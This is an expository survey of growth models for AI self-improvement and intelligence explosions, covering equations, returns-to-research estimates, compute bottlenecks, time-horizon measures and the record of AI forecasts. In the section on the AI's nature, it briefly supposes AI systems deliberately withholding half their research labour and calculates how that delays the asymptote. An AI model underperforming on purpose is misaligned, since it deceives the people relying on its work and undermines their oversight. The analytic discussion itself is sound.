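In the forecasts based on the brain, algorithms improved at a fixed rate. A fixed rate stops making sense once AI systems do the research, because each improvement then changes how fast the next one arrives. Good claimed in 1965 that this feedback would lead to an "intelligence explosion". From 1985 onwards, several researchers modelled it with equations relating the speed of progress to the progress already made.

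### Infinity in a finite number of years

The American AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines as able as human scientists joining the researchers who make computing cheaper. Let c be the size of this research community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on machines. Then

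dc/dt = Rx  
d(ln x)/dt = ac.

The first equation says that a given budget adds more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second says that the percentage growth of x is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant a (about 0.173) so that the human community alone would double x every four years, which was roughly the pace in 1985. Together the equations give

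dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the c² term, the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, this takes about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21. A forecaster could therefore get the date roughly right despite a large error in the budget.

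Solomonoff expected ten thousand human-level machines to cost $100 million in 2025. Assuming spending of $10 million a year, he put the "infinity point" about 11 years later, or around 2036. He thought the community would grow at least a hundredfold by then, partly because copying a trained machine costs much less than training the first one. He did not expect anything to become infinite, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying.

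Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a simpler model that Moravec based on Vinge's essay. Computer speed V depends on knowledge X, with V = e^X. A human team of constant size adds knowledge steadily, so speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dV/dt = V². Starting from V = 1, speed becomes infinite at t = 1. The human team would have made computers only 2.7 times as fast by then. Moravec thought this link between knowledge and speed was far too optimistic, but found that many weaker links also led to infinite speed.

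Kurzweil avoided infinity by letting computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of knowledge. Sandberg questioned why knowledge would not affect those resources, and noted that any such effect would bring the infinity back.

Chalmers gives an example that needs no calculus. Suppose designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and the designers run on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

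### How the exponent decides the outcome

The standard equation for self-improvement is

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A is some measure of AI capability, k sets the initial pace, and p is the growth exponent. Moravec's equation has p = 2, and so does Solomonoff's once c is large. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If p is exactly 1, it stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, it keeps rising.

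Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = e^(kt) when p = 1, and otherwise

A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)).

When p is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((p − 1)k). There the curve has a vertical asymptote, which means that A passes every finite level before that date. With k = 1 per year, capability multiplies as follows:

| Growth exponent p | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
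|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | vertical asymptote |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | vertical asymptote | – |

The four curves look almost alike at first. After a year, p = 0.9 and p = 1 differ by about 5%, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI capability. Nine years later they differ by a factor of more than 20, and the other two curves are beyond the chart's range.

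An error in k changes the forecast much less than an error in p. If p is 1.1 and k is 10% higher than expected, the asymptote comes at about year 9 instead of year 10. But if p is 1.05, it comes at year 20, and if p is 1.01, at year 100. The forecast is this sensitive to p mainly when p is close to 1. Raising p from 2 to 2.1 moves the date by only about a month.

Anyone who knew p and k exactly could calculate the whole curve, so it is unpredictable only because their values are unknown. Sandberg's survey also includes a different kind of model by Kay Hamacher, who objected that the growth equations ignored competition and coordination. He modeled a market in which each round's price sets the next round's supply. For some supply and demand curves the market is chaotic, and a tiny error in estimating today's prices grows exponentially. Forecasts would eventually fail even if everyone understood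 the AI perfectly.

Some economists reject any model that reaches infinity. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen required knowledge to be finite at every future date and positive at every past one, which leaves only p = 1. Sandberg replied that a model need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities but is useful far enough from them.

But a good fit to the past does not show when a model will stop working. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this explosive type to historical world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve had stopped fitting the data by the 1970s, and the population on the predicted date was a little over eight billion.

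### Deriving the exponent from economics

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a growth model in which new ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers adapted it to AI. Jones's central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

- A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software: how much research labour it supplies per unit of computing power.
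- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which Jones took to be at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

With a constant number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential, because β pulls the exponent below 1. AI changes this by supplying the labour. If C is the computing power devoted to research, AI labour is L = CA, so more efficient software means more researchers. Substituting this gives

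dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

If C is fixed, this is the standard equation with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Growth reaches an asymptote only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. In steady growth, each doubling of research effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. Some authors use the letter r for this ratio, while Ord uses it for the exponent p. The two are different numbers, although p is above 1 exactly when λ/β is. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, which puts the asymptote at year 10 in the table. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.2 but lowers p to 1.05, which moves the asymptote to year 20 for the same k. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.7, p is 0.9 and there is no asymptote.

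In Jones's model, an exponent of 2 requires λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. Solomonoff and Moravec got explosions because their early equations implicitly assumed both.

### How large the next improvement would be

Chalmers's version of Good's argument ends with AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. It relies on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent, and each generation takes the same time, growth is exponential. That corresponds to p = 1, the dividing line between slowing down and exploding, so a slight departure from proportionality in either direction changes the type of growth.

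The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the improvements might keep shrinking. If the first is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as an improvement of at least some fixed size. That answers the formal objection but leaves open whether another step of that size is always available.

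Chalmers defended the thesis by observing that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), calls this a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Both criticisms are sound, and one observation at the start of a curve cannot show that its exponent stays at 1.

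In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much extra intelligence a mind gains by investing its intelligence in improving itself, and compared this with a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to less than one. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the figure was 1.0006. Enrico Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate in advance that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and it did. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood thinking machines well enough to make a comparable calculation, though people might still work out which side of the threshold they were on.

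Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. If intelligence got much harder to improve as it rose, each later advance should have taken far longer to evolve. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection is also slow and wasteful, and early humans could not use their better brains to redesign the brain. Because an AI could redesign itself, Yudkowsky expected any self-improving system either to get stuck early or to get past that point and accelerate.

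This is better evidence than the comparison with Turing because it covers several million years. But it comes from one line of descent and ends at human level, so it is weak evidence of how difficulty rises beyond that. Yudkowsky acknowledged two other problems, that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was, and that selection for intelligence had probably become stronger over the period, which could hide diminishing returns.

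### Does improvement get harder?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the rate of change of intelligence as

dI/dt = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. If the system supplies most of the effort, optimisation power rises with I, and constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom also considered recalcitrance that falls as 1/I. In his example, a constant human effort at first doubles the system's capability every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, its capability doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. The exponent is again close to 2 once I is large.

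Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had kept capability doubling. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that intelligence has not kept pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

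Correcting for the rise in research effort changes the result only slightly. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, chips improved roughly three-million-fold, or about 21 doublings, while effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Chips therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. The effort needed for another doubling rose, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance by the effort needed for another unit, which fell enormously. If λ is 1, these figures lower the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which is still explosive. Faster chips could have driven such an explosion only if they had done the research themselves, and only until money, energy or the size of atoms stopped it.

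Thorstad's case therefore depends more on the claim that intelligence lags behind hardware. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. As Ord points out, linear gains in rating mean that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

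The growth exponent p also depends on the scale used to measure A. If A grows with p = 1.1, then A² grows with p = 1.05, although both reach infinity at the same time. An estimate of p is therefore meaningless until someone says what A measures. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much faster an improved system makes the next improvement, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure this.

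Thorstad makes four other objections: sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. The first objection requires a reason to think an exponent of 1.1 is less likely than 0.9. The fact that most growth eventually slows is only a weak reason, since an explosion could stop far above human level. In Jones's model, the growing difficulty of finding ideas prevents an explosion only if β is larger than λ. The bottleneck objection is stronger. If a process spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that AI can speed up without limit and one-tenth on a step it cannot, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

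Yudkowsky partly answered this by arguing that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around an obstacle. It would choose the improvements that produce gains soonest. A gain of 0.1% an hour, compounded for a year, multiplies capability more than 6,000 times, whereas a new chip factory might give a hundredfold gain once. But the quick gains must last, and Thorstad questions whether they do.

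Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, changed one assumption in Bostrom's equation. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the rise in optimisation power and growth becomes linear. To see whether it would rise, he examined prediction, which he took to be part of any improvement in intelligence. A system can improve its predictions in four ways:

1. It can calculate more accurately what its data imply, but only until the calculation is perfect.
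2. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
3. It can start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
4. It can get better data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concluded that rewriting its own code would not let a system improve its predictions explosively, and that anyone worried about AI should pay attention to data and hardware. He did not regard the argument as decisive. Even if accuracy or speed has a limit, present systems may be far below it and could improve a great deal before reaching it. Yudkowsky had also objected to earlier arguments that treated a self-improving system as isolated, since a real one could rent computers or run experiments. Benthall's point is more useful as a limit on speed, because even very fast minds have to wait for experiments, as More argued in 1998.

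### Where the nature of the AI enters

No symbol in these equations stands for a motive. The equations give the same curve for AIs that do the same work, whether those AIs love research, want something unrelated or want nothing. Yudkowsky set aside any AI that might prefer not to improve quickly, so that he could ask how fast one could improve if it tried. Chalmers allowed for motives only among the "defeaters" of his argument, the things that could stop people or machines from using their abilities.

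AI systems' motives can still affect how much work they do. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the asymptote comes at year 10. If the systems withhold half their labour throughout, k falls by about a third and the asymptote moves to year 15, but p does not change. To prevent the explosion, they would have to withhold a growing share of their labour as they became more capable.

The value of k also depends on how much computing power an AI researcher needs. If it needs a tenth of what forecasters expected, the same chips can run ten times as many researchers. With λ at 0.6, k is then about four times as large, and the asymptote comes after two and a half years instead of ten.

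AI's strengths and weaknesses can affect the exponent. The substitution L = CA assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If it cannot do some essential part, people become the bottleneck and the model no longer applies. The value of λ may differ too. Solomonoff suspected that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, whereas human scientists have to put theirs into words. That would put λ above 1, but copies of a single system might all try the same idea first, which would lower λ.

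Thorstad argues that ideas would get harder to find for AI researchers as well as human ones, because "fishing-out is a feature of problems, not agents". If so, β would be much the same for any kind of mind, and economists could learn about it from human research. This is plausible for limits set by physics, but less convincing for ideas that are hard only because people are bad at finding them. An AI with different abilities might find those ideas easily and struggle with others.

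The version based on Jones's model also makes no allowance for better researchers. As Ord notes, A measures the efficiency of AI labour, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of research labour. In Vinge's terms, it covers weak superhumanity but not strong superhumanity. Sandberg thought that a model of rising intelligence would require understanding superhuman minds in general, or at least some limit on what they can do and how fast they can grow.

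## Which unknown decides whether AI progress explodes, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to put measured values into the equations for self-improving AI. Most of them studied a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress in which computing hardware and human staff stay fixed. Software gives the fastest feedback because a company can use a better program for research almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. The estimates are rough, but researchers can use them to ask which unknown adds most to the uncertainty about an explosion, and whether it has much to do with the nature of the AI.

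### How strong the returns to research are

Over a period of steady growth, the returns to research, r, equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every 12 months and research effort doubles every 15, r is 1.25, which is above the threshold of 1 that an explosion requires.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the two growth rates in several areas of software and put r between 1 and 4. The same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden took a central value of 1.2 from computer vision. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues had found a value below 1 for chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, and found values above 1 for computer vision and language models.

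| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies clear of it.

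Davidson and Houlden also thought there was about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out an example from Ho and Whitfill's figures. The average values are 1.40 for λ, the exponent on research labour, and 1.01 for β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes five weeks. The example assumes that AI does all the research and that no shortage of chips or data slows progress.

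The time a tenfold speed-up takes also depends on λ, which r alone does not determine. At a λ of 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but Jones took λ to be at most 1. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes 17 months if λ is 1.40, 23 months if it is 1, and 44 months if it is 0.5.

The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Companies greatly increased the computing power they used for training over the years these estimates cover, and some software improvements work well only at large scale, so r would be lower than estimated if hardware were fixed. But most estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and miss gains from later training and better tools. Chan and colleagues also point out that the growth models have been tested only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

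### Whether research would run out of chips

AI researchers find out what works by training models, so millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% went into experiments.

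In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. At 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without more computing power. Above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of it. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research computing as the input, which would allow an explosion. When they instead counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, they got −0.10, which is indistinguishable from 0 and would rule out an explosion.

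The difference depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, more efficient software doesn't help. A company whose chips can run ten experiments, each a tenth the size of its largest training run, can still run only ten after an improvement that makes every run twice as efficient. If small experiments reliably show what will work at large scale, the shortage of computing power is much less serious. Chan and colleagues thought the evidence was too thin to decide which is true.

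An AI could also get around the shortage by choosing its experiments better, so its particular strengths matter here. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas, or "taste", from carrying them out, and many expected taste to be harder to automate.

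AI systems have since improved at one part of taste. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

This is some evidence that taste wouldn't hold AI back for long, but deciding which questions are worth asking may be harder than deciding what to do next. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that nobody can recognise a field-changing idea in advance, so it is unclear how anyone would train a model to have one.

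In the interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher, much like Vinge, compared the singularity to an "event horizon" that they could not see past. The most frequently mentioned limits were computing power (11 interviews) and data (5). Neither depends on a machine's goals. The sample was not representative, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

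### Explosions without an asymptote

Even with plenty of chips, each round of improvement takes time. In the standard equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches a vertical asymptote, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A,

which behaves as follows:

1. The percentage growth rate is log A. It rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential.
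2. The logarithm of A grows at a rate equal to itself, which means that it grows exponentially.
3. Squaring A doubles its logarithm. That takes about 0.69 units of time, however large A already is.
4. To reach infinity, A would have to square itself infinitely many times. Because every squaring takes equally long, it never gets there.

If time is in years and A starts at 2, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and more than a million after three. Ord thinks such growth could occur if each automated researcher benefited slightly from the size of the whole research community. On its own, this is a narrow possibility, because slightly more duplication of work would prevent it.

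The possibility applies much more broadly once the model includes generation time, the time one round of AI building better AI takes. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but real systems improve in steps. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so there is no vertical asymptote, however fast the gains grow.

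An asymptote therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. Halving the time each generation takes is enough, as in Chalmers's example of designers who keep doubling their own speed. Generations that take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, and only about 12,000 of them fit into ten years. If infinitely many generations do fit into a finite time, the gains don't have to grow, and adding the same fixed amount each time is enough.

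Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a fixed model in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly. A large training run can take three months or more, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up until generation times reached a minimum, then continue as a very fast exponential, and eventually level off.

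The floor then matters more to a forecaster than the date of any asymptote. If each round doubles capability, a floor of one month per round allows about 4,000-fold growth in a year, and a floor of one week allows more than a quadrillion-fold. The floor depends on how long training and experiments take, which people can measure, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it. The floor could change if a new kind of AI learned without long training runs.

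Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote, because an asymptote depends on the whole curve. An r above 1 today is only weak evidence that r will stay there. A speed-up can also be dangerous without becoming an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

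### Two conditions for an explosion

Models that treat research labour as a single quantity imply that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

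Tadepalli instead modelled research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks, so an AI that does the same task better also counts as more efficient. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

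capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort] > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli set at 0.61. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on its own tasks, but the project is held up until people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines the speed of progress.

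Tadepalli estimated that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

The capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli inferred them from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software and research tasks and records how long they take. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

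Tadepalli combined that trend with the spread of task lengths. In the baseline, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Software accounts for 46% of the growth in the horizon, and larger training runs for the rest. The capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence. The 95% interval was 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns. The median for the capability returns was 2.01, below the baseline because the ranges for some inputs extend further down than up.

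| Which conditions hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability | 37% |
| Only efficiency | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, and it would change with different ranges. Tadepalli says it is not a probability. The more informative result is that efficiency returns were the smaller of the two in 80% of draws.

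The paper also uses the first-order Sobol index to measure how much each unknown matters. The index is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that would be resolved by learning that unknown alone. Here the outcome is whether a draw produces an explosion.

Learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress explodes, and learning the other five inputs together would resolve 24%. Among those five, the growth of research effort alone would resolve 11%, and none of the rest would resolve more than 2%. The remaining 31% comes from the interaction between efficiency progress and the other inputs, so resolving it requires knowing both. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

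On these figures, the biggest unknown in predicting an explosion in AI progress is how fast the cost of running AI falls at a given level of performance. This is a bigger obstacle than our ignorance of what AI is like, and companies could measure it without resolving questions about a machine's motives or understanding.

But the ranking depends on the range given to each input. Tadepalli's figure for efficiency progress is a weighted average of four estimates, three of which lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, is 0.09. Using that estimate alone would give efficiency returns of about 0.1 and no explosion, but it is far below Tadepalli's range for efficiency progress, which is 0.42 to 2.02.

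The growth of research effort may also be more uncertain than the model allows. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that rate instead would put the efficiency returns above 4. An input can resolve little of the uncertainty because the model gives it a narrow range.

The model also omits several things that could change the outcome. It includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but not the power needed for experiments or training, so it cannot test the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. It assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, which makes it unsuitable for studying full automation. It treats an AI with far better research taste than any person as only more efficient at choosing experiments. Its data come from different periods, mostly before AI did much of the research.

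### Is the loop already speeding up?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already improves research enough to sustain the acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, each one-point gain required software to become about 15% more efficient. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research output by at least 15%.

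The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. That works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but that the gain per point was rising.

Their answer depends on the same unknown as Tadepalli's. One of the estimates they list puts software progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is too small under either estimate.

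AI's part in the research is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The rates Tadepalli took from earlier years may therefore be out of date. But neither company's figure shows that r has risen, because both describe the work that goes into research rather than the resulting progress. If efficiency and research effort both start to grow twice as fast, r stays the same.

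### Human working time as a yardstick

None of these models assumes that AI has human motives, but they do measure its abilities against human ones. Time horizon ranks tasks by how long they take a person, and Tadepalli assumed that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. An AI with unfamiliar strengths might finish a task that takes a person a week but fail one that takes an afternoon.

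There are already signs of this. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when people have 8 to 40 hours, but do poorly on complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

There is also little data on the long tasks that matter most. Tadepalli estimated the spread of long tasks from only 15 that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. Ord adds that an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI could do that kind of task reliably at any length, not that it had unlimited intelligence.

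If AI remains unable to do 5% of research work for reasons unrelated to task length, the capability condition fails because the human-only share stops shrinking. But in Tadepalli's model, research capacity could still rise about 2,200-fold before people became an absolute limit, or 20-fold if tasks could not substitute for one another at all. Either increase would transform the field without counting as an explosion in the model's sense.

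Estimates of the automated workforce also use people as a unit. Chan and colleagues divided the roughly ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours. That gives about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation treats each copy of the model as a separate researcher. The values of λ and β also come from human research and may not carry over to machines.

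Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the link between AI capability and research output depends on how people and AI systems differ, which researchers understand poorly. They argue, though, that measuring how much research output rises with each gain in capability may be enough. That is reasonable for the next model or two, but over a longer period, the nature of the AI determines whether today's measurement still applies.

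Tadepalli's 45% cannot include this doubt, because the model has no input for it. An invented example shows how much it could matter. Suppose AI might stay bad at a class of research tasks large enough to rule out an explosion. Suppose also that whether such a class exists is independent of everything in the model, and that Tadepalli's draws are right if it does not exist.

| Chance that such tasks exist | Resolved by learning whether they exist | Resolved by learning the rate of efficiency progress |
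|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 32% | 15% |

The rate of efficiency progress is the larger unknown for someone who puts the chance of such an obstacle below about 32%, but above that, what AI will be unable to do matters more.

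## Forecasts of AI checked against events, 1950s–2026

People have predicted when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The record of these forecasts helps to show how far to trust the judgements used in models of AI progress, and whether forecasters misjudge the nature of AI or its pace.

### Ninety-five dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed MIRI, had collected them by searching the literature. Only 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

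Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the year to which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median answer if a prediction combined several experts. Some forecasters had predicted when AI would be slightly below human level, or when it would be superintelligent. He left those dates unchanged because there were about as many of each kind.

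The predicted dates varied widely, with some experts fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Predictions that stay twenty years ahead in every decade are little help in estimating when AI will arrive.

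A spreadsheet error led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts identified the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The split between experts and non-experts in the counts above is therefore unreliable, but the wide spread of dates doesn't depend on that split.

They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the half-joking claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. This counts against the law, but it doesn't rule out the looser claim that people like to predict AI will arrive within their lifetimes.

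Armstrong and Sotala had expected a poor record, because experts develop good judgement mainly where they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Since 2025, forecasters of AI have had feedback within months.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes forecasts with specific dates and explains each change to them. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave his median as 2028 and compared the scenario to an "80th percentile fast" one.

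Newspapers later exaggerated the delay by comparing the mode of the old forecast with the median of a new one. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects them with a history of the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. Both men forecast when there will be AI that is, roughly, at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

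| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

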